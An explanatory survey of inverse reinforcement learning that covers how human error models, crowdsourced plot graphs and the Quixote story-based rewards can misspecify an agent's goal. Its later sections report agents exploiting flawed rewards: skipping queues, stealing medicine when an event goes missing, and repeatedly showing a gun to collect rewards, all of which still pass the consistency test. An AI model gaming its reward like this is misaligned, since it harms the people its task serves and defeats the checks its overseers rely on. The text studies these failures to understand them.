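Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, needs an explicit account of how people make mistakes. The common assumption introduced earlier, that people choose better options more often, is called the Boltzmann model. It gives the probability of choosing an option a as

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

The sum runs over all available options b. V is the value of an option, including what it leads to later, and β measures how carefully the person chooses. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always chooses the best option.

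Suppose that someone pays in 80 per cent of cases and leaves without paying in 20 per cent. The odds are four to one, so the model requires that

β × (value of paying − value of not paying) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

If β is 1, the difference in value is 1.39. A very careful person with a β of 10 would choose the same way if the difference were only 0.14, and a careless person with a β of 0.1 would do so if it were 13.9. The behaviour determines only the product of carefulness (β) and preference (the difference in value), just as the texts determined only the product of p and q.

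This can matter when a designer adds a penalty by hand. If the penalty for waiting in a queue is 5 units, an agent that infers a difference of 13.9 will wait, while one that infers 1.39 will leave. But if all the values come from the same person's choices, a wrong β changes only their scale. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a learner with the wrong β still infers a reward that correctly ranks all possible ways of behaving, if the rest of the model is right.

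The proof assumes that the person is equally careful throughout the task. Suppose someone chooses between two medicines with β at 10 and between two carrier bags with β at 1, and picks the better option 80% of the time in both cases. The difference in value between the bags is then ten times the difference between the medicines. A learner that assumes the person is equally careful in both choices would infer that the two differences are equal.

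### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

The 80–20 choice also fits a β of −1 and a difference of −1.39. On this reading, the person would rather not pay and usually chooses the option they like less. This is implausible, but the behaviour alone does not rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how general the problem is. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the person's wishes into actions and includes all of the person's biases. They then suppose that a learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could add nothing.

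Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces that behaviour. A learner that makes no assumption about the planner therefore has no basis for choosing between rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann add, using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, that such a learner also has no safe course of action. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half the worst possible loss under some compatible reward function.

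Scientists often deal with this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. This doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are very short. In Maya's case, one is that she wants nothing and simply does what she does. Another is that, at each moment, she wants to do what she is doing, whether she is stroking a dog or leaving without paying. A third is that she hates everything she does and always chooses what she hates most.

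Any complete explanation of Maya's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it. These absurd explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are always among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it has to specify the form and strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. An explanation would have to cover both this effect and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

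They present the claim about length as a conjecture, and it depends on using a reasonable programming language, since a language can be designed to give any explanation a short name. But another part of their argument does not need the conjecture. If a sensible explanation fits the behaviour, so does its reverse, in which the person has the opposite wishes and consistently acts against them. Reversing both the wishes and the way the person acts on them makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot show whether Maya wants her medicine or wants to avoid it and fails at every step.

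People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity, called normative assumptions. A designer can build some of these into a learner, such as the assumption that people do not usually act against their own interests. The result rules out learning such assumptions from behaviour alone, but does not show that a learner needs very many of them.

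### When a small error in the model causes a large one

Any model of human mistakes that a designer chooses will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate worked out which errors in such a model are harmless, assuming unlimited observations and accurate knowledge of the environment. Their most encouraging result is that a learner using the Boltzmann model finds a reward whose best behaviour is correct for a wide range of real people. This only requires that people sometimes try every action and that they choose the best actions most often in each situation.

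With two options, this means demonstrators must choose the better one more than half the time, much like the limit on wrong labels in Angluin and Laird's theorem. If nine in ten demonstrators skip payment, the condition fails. Even when it holds, the result guarantees only that the learner will find the best behaviour, not that it will rank the alternatives correctly, so if the card machine breaks, the learner may choose the wrong substitute.

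Other standard assumptions leave less room for error. A learner that assumes people never make mistakes has no guarantee if they make any. All the standard models also need the correct discount rate, which measures how much less people value a reward when it comes later. At a rate of 0.99, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 99 per cent as much. Published estimates of human discount rates vary widely.

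A small error in the assumed discount rate can matter. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for joining a queue and takes away 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the later loss is worth 990 points, so the gain and loss cancel and do not affect behaviour. A learner that assumes this rate cannot infer from behaviour whether the person's reward function includes them. At a rate of 0.98, the loss is worth only 980 points, so each visit to the queue gives a net gain of 10 points. If getting the medicine is worth 5 points, an agent with this reward function will keep joining and leaving the queue.

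These cancelling rewards can be arbitrarily large, so any difference in the discount rate, however small, can have this effect. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), proved this using a distance between reward functions that runs from 0 to 1. Two reward functions at distance 0 rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Most unrelated pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, the learner cannot guarantee that its reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one.

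The same holds if the learner is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. A bet that wins or loses 1,000 points is worth zero points on average at even odds, but 20 points if the chance of winning is 51 per cent. A learner that wrongly assumes even odds cannot tell whether the person's reward includes the bet.

Slight errors in the observed behaviour can be just as serious. Under the Boltzmann model with β at 1, someone who prefers paying by 0.01 units pays 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference pays 49.75 per cent of the time. It would take about 160,000 observed choices to place the first figure two standard errors above one half. If the person is nearly indifferent, getting the direction of the preference wrong does little harm. But a careless person might choose in the same way about something important, and then the mistake would do serious harm.

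Skalse and Abate describe these results as a serious challenge to using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what people want, but the theorems concern the worst case. A learner biased towards small or simple rewards would be unlikely to infer a 990-point bonus for joining a queue. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the restriction does not exclude the true one. For example, if only one event can carry a reward, an error in the discount rate no longer changes which behaviour is best.

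How accurate an inferred reward must be also depends on its purpose. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that someone who infers a reward only to imitate a person better does not need the person's true motives. A wrong inference is more dangerous when an agent will pursue the inferred reward in new circumstances, where two explanations of the same behaviour can lead to different actions.

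### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* also contains a worst-case theorem, but is more optimistic. To prove the theorem, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan constructed a hypothetical person whose behaviour differs from the model only at the actions that appear in the data. In their example, the person becomes a billion times as likely to choose actions in a tiny range around the single observed one, but only for certain values of the reward. Real human biases are unlikely to be confined to the actions that appear in the data.

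They then proved that errors stay limited under two main conditions. One is that a unique reward fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the probability of each observed action has a single, clearly defined peak as the reward changes. Hong and colleagues explain it with ice cream. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause them to prefer vanilla. Under these conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most

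(2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's actual choices, and c measures how sharply the probabilities peak. Suppose a person pays 70 per cent of the time, but the model, given the person's true reward, predicts 80 per cent. D is then about 0.028. If all the probabilities stay between 10 and 90 per cent, c is 0.09 in a simple choice between two options, and the error in the inferred difference in value is at most 0.79. If the model overstates the tendency to pay by the same amount for every reward, the actual error is 0.54. Because the person pays less often than the model predicts, the learner underestimates how much the person cares about paying.

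Because the bound applies to the squared error, halving D reduces the limit on the error itself by only about 29 per cent. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For someone who undervalues the future, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* gives a limit on D that grows in proportion to the error in the discount rate. With five possible actions and rewards of at most 1, the limit is about 0.4 for discount rates of 0.50 and 0.51, but 500 for rates of 0.98 and 0.99.

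Hong and colleagues also tested whether better models of people led to better inferences. In three small grids, a simulated person could stop at a nearby reward or take a riskier route to a larger one. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping in the wrong direction, and others undervalued later rewards. They ran similar tests in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and collected landing attempts from ten people. These people tended not to allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. As the assumed model came closer to their behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell.

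These experiments favoured the method in two ways. First, the learner had to find only a single number, either the size of the larger reward or the position of the landing pad, so there could be no large positive and negative rewards that cancelled out. Second, in the test with human data, the researchers improved the model by mixing in increasing amounts of the behaviour they had recorded. A designer who doesn't know how people behave might improve a model in most situations but make it worse in an important one.

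Skalse and Abate criticise the proof itself, arguing that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers that define two reward functions. Doubling every reward changes these numbers a lot without changing what an agent should do, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but call for opposite actions. The positive result is therefore most convincing when the designer already knows the form of the reward and needs to estimate only a few quantities.

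A learner can benefit more from knowing what kind of mistakes people make than from people making fewer of them. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew the type of irrationality with learners that always assumed the Boltzmann model, in randomly generated problems and a simulated driving task. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann model harmed inference much more than the differences between types of irrationality did. In one example, a person who looks only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without considering a better one further away. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that the distant reward cannot be much better.

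The same work found that a learner with the right model can sometimes infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. The Boltzmann model suggests why. If a person chooses the better of two options 80% of the time, a learner that knows how careful the person is can estimate how much better that option is. If the person always chose it, the learner could tell only that it was better.

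The learner has to get its knowledge of people's biases from somewhere. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn these biases from demonstrations of several similar tasks. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* reports that they concluded this was difficult without prior knowledge of the biases.

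## Cleaning crowdsourced stories: what the Scheherazade system keeps and discards

When learners pool examples, mistakes that authors make independently tend to cancel out. The Scheherazade system applies this idea to stories. *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives* (Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl, 2012) presented the system as a way to turn short stories by paid workers into an interactive narrative on any topic. It merges the stories into a plot graph, a map of the events in a situation that records which events must come before others and which exclude each other. A good plot graph of a trip to the pharmacy would keep the steps that most customers share and leave out incidental details such as Maya's dog.

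Li finds the events by assuming that people mention important events more often than unimportant ones. This helps remove stray details, but it also makes the system less likely to keep any step that most writers find too obvious to write down.

### Rules for the writers

Some of the cleaning happens before any software runs. Li asked writers for complete stories with one activity per sentence. He supplied names for the characters so that the software would not have to work out who "she" was. He asked for the past tense because the parser, a program that analyses grammar, sometimes mistook a present-tense verb such as "purchase" for a noun. He also advised against quoted speech because it usually adds a second verb to the sentence.

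These rules reduce differences in wording. Li also corrected spelling and pronouns by hand and rejected the worst stories, so the software never processed raw text and might do worse on unscreened stories.

The rules were much less effective at preventing omissions. In early experiments, people describing a restaurant visit tended to mention finding a table or sitting down, but not both, since one obviously follows the other. For the final experiment, Li's instructions included this pair as an example of events not to leave out, but he found that this had little effect.

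### Grouping sentences into events

The software then has to recognise that "John handed Sally a note" and "John gave Sally a letter" describe the same event. The parser breaks each sentence into pairs of related words, such as a verb and its subject (handed, John) or a verb and its object (handed, note). The system then compares subjects with subjects and objects with objects, using WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. Two words count as similar if the narrowest category containing both is specific.

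Pairs of words far from the main verb usually describe details, so they count for less. Their weight is

exp(−0.2(d₁ + d₂ − 2))

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the main word in the two sentences, counted in grammatical links. At a distance of one link in both sentences, the weight is 1, and at three links it is 0.45. The system finds the best way to match the pairs in one sentence with those in the other, then takes a weighted average of their similarities.

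The system also considers how far through the story each sentence comes, because grammar can't separate every pair of events. At a cinema, for example, people may wait in line for tickets and later wait in line for popcorn.

The system groups the sentences with a clustering algorithm called OPTICS. The algorithm starts at one sentence and keeps moving to whichever unvisited sentence is easiest to reach from those it has visited, recording the distance each time. The distances stay small among sentences that describe the same event and jump when the algorithm leaves the group, so on a chart they form a series of valleys. Each valley that is deep enough and has a fairly flat floor becomes an event, and the system discards the sentences outside the valleys.

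This step deals with differences in wording and irrelevant events. It removes the dog if few other authors mention one. It also removes the sentence about recognising tablets by their smell, but only because that sentence is rare. If a third of the authors had written it, it would have become an event, since the clustering does not depend on what a robot can do. Matching events to a robot's actions is a separate, later task.

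Some differences in wording remain. The bank-robbery graph has one event in which Sally gives John the bag and another in which John takes it. In many stories these are probably the same action described from two sides.

### How many genuine mentions are lost

Li compared the software's groups with the ones he had made by hand. For bank robbery, precision (the share of the software's links between sentences that also exist in the hand-made groups) was 0.85, and recall (the share of the hand-made links that the software found) was 0.59.

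Suppose 11 sentences describe the robber pulling out a gun, so that joining them takes ten links. If the software keeps seven together and discards the other four, it makes six of the ten links, and recall is 0.6. If it instead splits the 11 sentences into two groups, it loses only one link. A recall of 0.59 therefore suggests that the software dropped or scattered many genuine mentions, rather than just dividing some events in two.

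Across the nine collections, recall ranged from 0.36 for making coffee to 0.69 for the fast-food restaurant. For buying medicine at a pharmacy, it was 0.51.

Li argues that precision matters more than recall for this task. He also tested a statistical method based on short sequences of words, which had higher recall in seven of the nine collections but lower precision in all of them. For stories about discovering a husband's affair, it raised recall from 0.40 to 0.52 but cut precision from 0.82 to 0.32. Most of its links there were false, so a graph built from them would have combined many unrelated actions into single events. His choice of OPTICS is reasonable, but its lower recall mainly affects steps that few of the story writers mention.

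A step with 40 mentions can lose 16 of them and still form a clear group. A rare step may never form one. Li notes that many groups contain only four or five sentences, so suppose that the system needs five. If 5 per cent of authors mention a step, 60 stories contain three mentions on average, and the chance of at least five is

1 − Σ (60 choose i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁶⁰⁻ⁱ ≈ 0.18

with i running from 0 to 4. Even with perfect clustering, the step would have only about an 18 per cent chance of getting into the graph. If the software also missed two in five mentions at random, the chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

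More stories would help in this case. With 200 stories and perfect clustering, the step would reach five mentions about 97 per cent of the time. At the rates Li paid, 200 stories would cost $120 to $200, compared with $36 to $60 for 60. Collecting more stories would not help with a step that nobody mentions.

People can also correct the groups. In a procedure Li tried on the bank-robbery stories, workers removed sentences that did not belong in a group and chose one sentence to summarise the rest. Workers then put the removed sentences into better groups where they could. Preliminary results suggested that this could raise purity, the share of sentences that belong to the main event in their group, from about 72 per cent with the software alone to 89.8 per cent. The procedure does not supply steps that the story writers left out.

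### Deciding which event comes first

Once it has the events, the system works out their order. For each pair, it counts the stories that mention both events and checks which event comes first. Li and colleagues treat this as a test of whether a coin is fair. If n stories mention both events and k of them put A first, the confidence that A comes before B is

Σ (n choose i) / 2ⁿ

with i running from 1 to k. This is almost exactly the chance that n tosses of a fair coin would give no more than k heads. The system accepts the order if the confidence is above a threshold, which works well at about 0.7.

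Suppose ten stories mention both showing a prescription and receiving the tablets. If six put the prescription first, the confidence is 847/1,024, or about 0.83, and the graph requires the prescription to come first. If the stories split evenly, the confidence is 637/1,024, or about 0.62, and the graph leaves the two events unordered.

The test corrects ordering mistakes like the one in Maya's story if they are random. If each author has a one-in-five chance of reversing the events, the chance that six or more of ten will do so is about 0.6 per cent. If most authors make the same mistake, the wrong order passes the test.

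The formula in Li's thesis is stricter because it stops the sum at k − 1. A six-to-four split then gives 0.62 and fails, while seven to three gives 0.83 and passes. The difference is greatest for rare events. Under the 2012 formula, two stories against one are enough to establish an order. Under the thesis formula, at least three stories must mention both events, and if only three do, they must all agree.

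Both versions turn a majority into a rule, because the graph requires A to come first whenever the test shows that A usually does. For example, customers in a fast-food restaurant can choose their food before or after they join the queue. Suppose 55 per cent choose first. If 1,000 stories reflected this split exactly, the confidence would be about 0.999, and the graph would forbid what 45 per cent of customers do. More stories make this error more likely, because they make a slight majority easier to detect.

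### Repairing the order

A high threshold excludes doubtful relations but also some correct ones. Li and colleagues therefore added a repair step that compares distances between events in the graph with average distances in the stories.

Suppose the graph puts entering the bank directly before approaching the counter but leaves handing over the note unordered. In the stories, handing over the note comes two events after entering, on average. Unordered events have a distance of 0, so the squared error for entering and handing over the note is (0 − 2)², or 4. If the system adds a relation from approaching the counter to handing over the note, the distance becomes 2 and the error falls to 0. The system keeps the new relation only if it reduces the average error over the whole graph and does not create a loop, such as A before B, B before C and C before A.

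Over 32 combinations of settings, this repair reduced the error by an average of 21.0 per cent for the fast-food graph and 7.5 per cent for the movie-date graph. The system chooses relations because they reduce this error, so the reduction does not show that they are correct. Li found that in some situations the graph matched human intuition better if the system added every candidate relation that did not create a loop, even when the error rose.

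Li also developed a second method, which keeps as many relations as possible without creating loops and prioritizes those with higher confidence. It often uses a threshold of only 0.5. The resulting graphs allow less variety, and Li suggests they suit situations where events follow a mostly fixed course.

### What 144 workers thought of the order

Li and colleagues checked the movie-date graph by asking 144 workers which event in a pair was more likely to come first. Workers could also answer that they could not tell. Each worker judged seven pairs, including two with obvious answers to catch careless responses.

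The workers agreed with the graph on 70 per cent of the adjacent pairs, in which one event comes directly before the other. They agreed with it on 28 per cent of the unordered pairs, which is below the 33 per cent that random answers would give.

The published percentages imply that the workers were unanimous about 12 of the 30 adjacent pairs, and the graph had the right order for all 12. The workers were also unanimous about five of the 29 unordered pairs, and for four of these they all chose an order that the graph lacked.

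Li and colleagues point out that they asked workers which order was more likely, whereas the graph records only necessary orders. A worker might think that a couple usually buy popcorn before using the bathroom, but not that they have to. This could explain many of the disagreements, though it is less convincing when every worker chose the same order. The graph is therefore more reliable when it requires an order than when it leaves one open. An agent that follows the graph can do two things in either order if the graph doesn't specify one, so it could leave a shop before paying if the graph did not put paying first.

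Li's second method also agreed with the workers on 70 per cent of adjacent pairs, and it did slightly better on unordered pairs, at 34 per cent. Both graphs used the groups Li had made by hand, so clustering errors did not affect these figures.

### Events that exclude each other

Authors describe different versions of the same situation, and merging them can produce a story that makes no sense. The fast-food graph that Li and colleagues published in 2012 included both the drive-through and the dining room, with nothing to stop a customer from using both on one visit. Li's later version looks for events that seldom appear in the same story, using their mutual information:

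Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))]

The sum covers the four combinations of the two events being present or absent. p(a, b) is the share of stories with a given combination, and p(a)p(b) is the share expected if the events were unrelated. The system marks two events as mutually exclusive if the total is above a threshold and the combined contribution of the two cases in which only one event appears is positive.

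Suppose that the robber escapes in 20 of 60 stories and the police arrest him in another 20. The mutual information between the two endings is about 0.17, using natural logarithms, well above the threshold of 0.05 that Li used for bank robbery. If each ending appeared in only six stories, the value would be about 0.01 and the system would miss the exclusion, because even unrelated events that rare would seldom appear in the same story.

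This step can turn an omission into a false rule. If half the writers mention only finding a table and the other half mention only sitting down, the formula treats the two as alternatives, although every customer did both. Similarly, in the movie-date graph, meeting at the theatre excludes going home. Li explains that when the couple meet at the theatre, writers usually have them say goodbye there and end the story. He counts this exclusion as correct, and it fits the stories, but a literal learner would conclude that people who meet at a theatre do not go home afterwards.

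The order test and the exclusion test can also contradict each other. Suppose most tellers either press an alarm or phone the police, but a few press the alarm and then phone. The graph might then require the alarm to come before the call but forbid both from happening in the same story, so nobody could phone the police. The system resolves this by making the first event optional, unless another route through the graph already avoids the conflict. An event marked optional for this reason isn't necessarily one that people often skip.

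### Stories generated from the graph

Generating new stories from a plot graph tests its events, order and exclusions together. The 2013 paper *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs* describes such stories as comparable in quality to simple ones written by untrained people. Li's thesis gives detailed results for bank robbery. He asked 450 people to edit stories until they made sense. The stories came from human authors, the graph or a random selection of the graph's events.

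| Average per story | Human authors | Plot graph | Random events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original length in events | 12.8 | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| Events added | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Events deleted | 0.30 | 0.76 | 2.29 |
| Events moved | 0.57 | 4.88 | 14.67 |

The generated stories are almost twice as long as the human ones because the graph can include steps that one author left out and others mentioned. Merging the human stories therefore repairs some random omissions.

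It can also make an occasional step compulsory. Waiting in line appeared in six of the 60 original stories and opening the door in nine, but these two events accounted for 64.5 per cent of the deletions from the generated stories. When the system generates a story, it treats each event as a condition for the events that follow, unless that event is optional, so a step that one author in ten mentions can become one that every robber must take. Without these two events, the generated stories needed about as few deletions as the human ones.

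The order of events was a greater weakness. Even after Li adjusted for story length, the editors moved about five times as many events in the generated stories as in the human ones. About a third of these changes produced an order that the graph also allowed, so either the graph was too permissive or the editors preferred the other order. The rest broke the graph's rules, though some of these may also have been matters of taste, such as moving the moment when the robber gets into his car from the end of the story to the beginning.

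Li concluded from the small number of additions that the system leaves out essential events no more often than human authors do. But the editors were human, and human readers fill in obvious steps without noticing that they are missing. If a story about a pharmacy never mentioned payment, many editors would probably not have added it.

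## Rewards built from stories: the Quixote experiments

A plot graph describes how a situation can unfold, but an agent in a virtual world can use it only if the agent's actions are matched to the graph's events. Quixote, Harrison and Riedl's system, does this matching after Li's method has cleaned the stories. A bad match changes the reward, so an agent can learn the wrong goal even if every story is correct.

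### Matching events to actions

Each action in the agent's world has a short written label. To compare it with the group of sentences that makes up an event, Harrison and Riedl use word2vec, a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. Quixote adds up the vectors of the words in each sentence and each label. The similarity between an event E and an action A is then

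sim(E, A) = (1/n) Σ cos(e, A)

The sum runs over the n sentences e that make up the event. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the average is above a threshold the designer chose, the action corresponds to the event. One event can correspond to several actions. If an event corresponds to none, Quixote deletes it from every story.

The score measures whether two pieces of text use related words, not whether the action does what the event describes. Because Quixote adds the vectors together, it ignores word order, so "Sally gives John the money" and "John gives Sally the money" would have a similarity of 1.

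### The trajectory tree and the reward

Quixote next combines the stories into a trajectory tree. Stories that begin with the same events share a path until they differ, and each complete path through the tree is one story. The agent starts at the beginning and moves to the next event whenever it performs an action that matches that event. An action that advances the story earns 2 times its similarity to the event, and every other action earns −1. Harrison and Riedl chose these numbers because they gave acceptable results in practice.

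The tree prevents the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly. Suppose entering a shop matches an event with a similarity of 0.8 and earns 1.6. Without the tree, an agent could enter the shop, leave, losing 1, and enter again, for a net gain of 0.6 each round. With the tree, entering advances the story only once, and the agent loses 1 if it goes in again. However, the agent has to learn what to do at each point in the tree, so the learning problem grows in proportion to the number of events in the tree.

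The effect of deleting an event is easiest to see in the pharmacy story. Suppose four events remain once the robot has entered the shop: waiting in line, paying, taking the medicine and leaving. Each matches an action with a similarity of 0.8, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If waiting is in the tree, the robot has to wait before any of the other actions can advance the story. Doing all four in order earns 6.4. If the robot skips the queue, the other three actions earn −1 each, for a total of −3.

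Now suppose Quixote finds no action similar enough to waiting and deletes the event. The robot earns 4.8 by going straight to the till and only 3.8 by waiting first, so it learns to skip the queue. It will wait only if the environment forces it to, for instance if the pharmacist refuses to serve anyone out of turn.

The same arithmetic gives longer stories a higher reward. If only some authors mention waiting in the queue, the tree contains both versions, and the robot earns 1.6 more by following the one that includes it. This helps to preserve steps that only some authors wrote down, but also irrelevant events that survive the cleaning. Stroking a dog could earn the robot up to 2. Walking to the dog and back would lose the robot at least that much, so it would have a reason to stop only if the dog were on its route.

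### Robbery World

Harrison and Riedl tested Quixote in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery involving John the robber, Sally the teller and the police. A single learner controls all of them and chooses one of 97 actions at each step. The robbery ends when John leaves with the money, when the police arrest him or when he dies.

The learner first trained without stories. When it received a reward for reaching any ending, the police arrived immediately and arrested John before he took anything. When it received a reward only if John left with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register, took the money and walked out without dealing with anyone. Both solutions are efficient, but in every human-written story John interacts with Sally or the police.

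For the remaining runs, Harrison and Riedl used the 60 bank-robbery stories that Li had collected. They cleaned these into about 350,000 plots, or possible versions of the robbery, most of which differed only slightly in the order of events. When the researchers matched events to actions by hand, the learner's behaviour followed one of these plots. They then used Quixote to do the matching at three thresholds.

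| Similarity threshold | Plots remaining | Points in the tree | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | The police play no part |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Close to the result with hand-made matches |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | Showing the gun counts as many different events |

At 0.8, Quixote matched none of the police's actions to the events that involved them, so it deleted those events, and the learner got no reward for bringing the police into the robbery.

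At 0.7, it still found no match for Sally taking the money out of the cash register or for the police arriving. The learner performed both steps anyway, presumably because Sally has to take out the money before she can hand it over, and the police have to arrive before they can arrest anyone.

At a similarity threshold of 0.6, Quixote accepted matches that made no sense. For example, none of the 97 actions reasonably corresponds to the event "John sees Sally", but some label was similar enough to pass. John could complete many events by repeatedly showing Sally his gun. The trajectory tree does not prevent this because it only blocks repeated rewards for the same event, and each time he shows the gun can count as a different event.

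A strict threshold therefore causes omissions and a loose one causes false matches. The middle setting worked best in Robbery World, but the researchers could tell this only by examining the behaviour, and a different environment might need a different threshold. A modern language model would probably match sentences to actions more accurately than a sum of word vectors, but it would still need a way to handle events that have no counterpart.

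Deleting events also has the practical benefit of shrinking the tree, which would be enormous if built from the full set of 350,000 plots. Harrison and Riedl take the smaller collections as some evidence that the method can handle large sets of stories, but the 11-point tree is small partly because it leaves out the police.

### Why every story-trained agent passed the test

Harrison and Riedl called a learner's behaviour consistent if its best sequence of actions corresponded to one of the plots used to train it. Both runs without stories failed this test. Every run with stories passed, including the one without police and the one in which John kept showing his gun.

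The test cannot detect a bad match because it uses the same matches as the reward. When Quixote deletes the police from the plots, it also deletes them from the standard the test uses to judge behaviour. When showing the gun earns the reward for seeing Sally, the test also counts it as seeing Sally. In the pharmacy example, if Quixote had deleted payment from every plot, a robot that took the medicine and walked out would pass the test.

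Harrison and Riedl acknowledge that most people would probably find the behaviour at 0.6 unnatural, although it is technically consistent. The test shows that the learner followed its reward, but checking whether the reward was right would have required comparing each run with the original stories using matches made by hand. The researchers judged the runs without stories by something close to this stricter standard, so the contrast between failing and passing exaggerates how much the automatic matching achieved.

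### Pharmacy World and its human judges

In a separate study, Harrison, Riedl and Siddhartha Banerjee tested the reward without the complications of crowdsourced text. They themselves wrote 213 stories about fetching medicine and matched the events to actions by hand, which produced a tree with 827 points. The agent acts in Pharmacy World, which has a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. It can buy weak drugs with money alone but needs a prescription for strong ones, and a medical examination fails to produce a prescription a quarter of the time.

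The reward also differed from the one in Robbery World. The agent earned 10 times an event's importance when that event advanced the story. The researchers defined importance as the share of the original stories that contained the event. The agent still lost 1 point for any other step. The trained agent went to the clinic for a prescription, withdrew money, bought the strong drugs and went home. If the clinic didn't give it a prescription, it tried the doctor's office after visiting the bank. If that failed too, it bought the weak drugs.

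The researchers then asked 83 people to watch pairs of recordings and choose the more humanlike agent. One recording always showed the Quixote agent. The other showed either an agent trained only to bring some drugs home or an agent that copied what the majority of three human players had done. The viewers made 199 comparisons.

In 108 comparisons with the simple-reward agent, raters chose Quixote 74 times, chose the other agent 20 times, and rated the two equal 14 times. In 91 comparisons with the agent based on human players, they chose Quixote 14 times, chose the human-based agent 42 times, and rated the two equal 35 times.

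Some of these votes were noise. When the first examination succeeded, the Quixote agent and the human-based agent behaved identically, yet viewers judged one more humanlike in 12 of 33 comparisons. But when an examination failed, the behaviour did differ. The human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else, while the Quixote agent stopped at the bank on the way to the doctor because that was more efficient. All of this behaviour was acceptable according to the stories, so an agent can stay within what the stories allow and still seem odd to people.

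The ratings support the idea that rewards from good stories can produce more natural behaviour than a single reward for finishing the task. They do not measure how Quixote copes with flawed stories, because the researchers wrote clean stories and matched them by hand. The viewers also judged how human the agents looked, not whether the agents had done the right thing.

### Which missing events lead to theft

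Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl next removed single events from the tree at random, to simulate an event that Quixote could not match. In most cases the agent still behaved acceptably. It began to steal when the missing event was withdrawing money, buying the strong drugs or buying the weak drugs.

In all three cases, the agent has to ask for the money or drugs before it can get them properly, but it can steal them without asking. Once the reward for the proper action is gone, each step only lowers the agent's total reward, so it takes the shorter route. A missing event therefore does the most harm when only convention keeps the agent from taking a shortcut.

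False matches can have the same effect. The researchers used word vectors to match the events to the actions in Pharmacy World, and many of the errors were harmless. "Go to pharmacy" matched both going inside and going outside, but the agent could never do both at once, so its behaviour did not change. But the event of buying strong drugs matched both purchasing them and picking them up. The agent stole the drugs unless purchasing earned enough extra reward to make up for the additional step of asking.

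Harrison and his colleagues suggest giving more reward to closer matches. How well this works can depend on how many authors mention the event. Suppose the similarity to the event is 0.9 for purchasing and 0.75 for picking up. If every story mentions buying the drugs, purchasing earns 9, minus 1 for asking, and picking them up earns 7.5, so the agent pays. If only half of the stories mention it, purchasing earns 4.5, minus 1 for asking, and picking up earns 3.75, so the agent steals, even though the similarities are the same and nothing about stealing in the stories has changed.

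The forum post *[Link] Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* quotes Riedl explaining that Quixote has not learned a rule against stealing and only prefers not to steal after emulating its stories. This follows from the reward, which subtracts the same 1 point for picking up somebody else's property as for taking a step down the street.

### Learning norms from examples of bad behaviour

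One way to give an agent something closer to a rule is to train it on stories that also show what people should not do. In *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019), Frazier, Al Nahian, Riedl, Harrison and colleagues point out that ordinary stories are poorly suited to this because writers often assume that readers already know the social norms. They turned to *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in an American children's magazine. The strip teaches children the difference between good and bad behavior through Gallant, who always behaves properly, and Goofus, who always behaves badly.

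The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017. They labelled everything Gallant did as good and everything Goofus did as bad, and replaced the characters' names with pronouns so that a model could not rely on them. After training on half of the sentences, the language model BERT classified 90.8 per cent of the rest correctly, compared with 61.4 per cent without this training. Twenty people doing the same task agreed with the strip's labels 81.8 per cent of the time.

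The model's higher score does not mean that it understood good behaviour better than the people did, because the correct answer was whatever the strip implied and the model had seen hundreds of labelled examples from the same strip. The labelling rule could also produce wrong labels, since a sentence that merely described the situation would count as bad if it appeared in a panel about Goofus.

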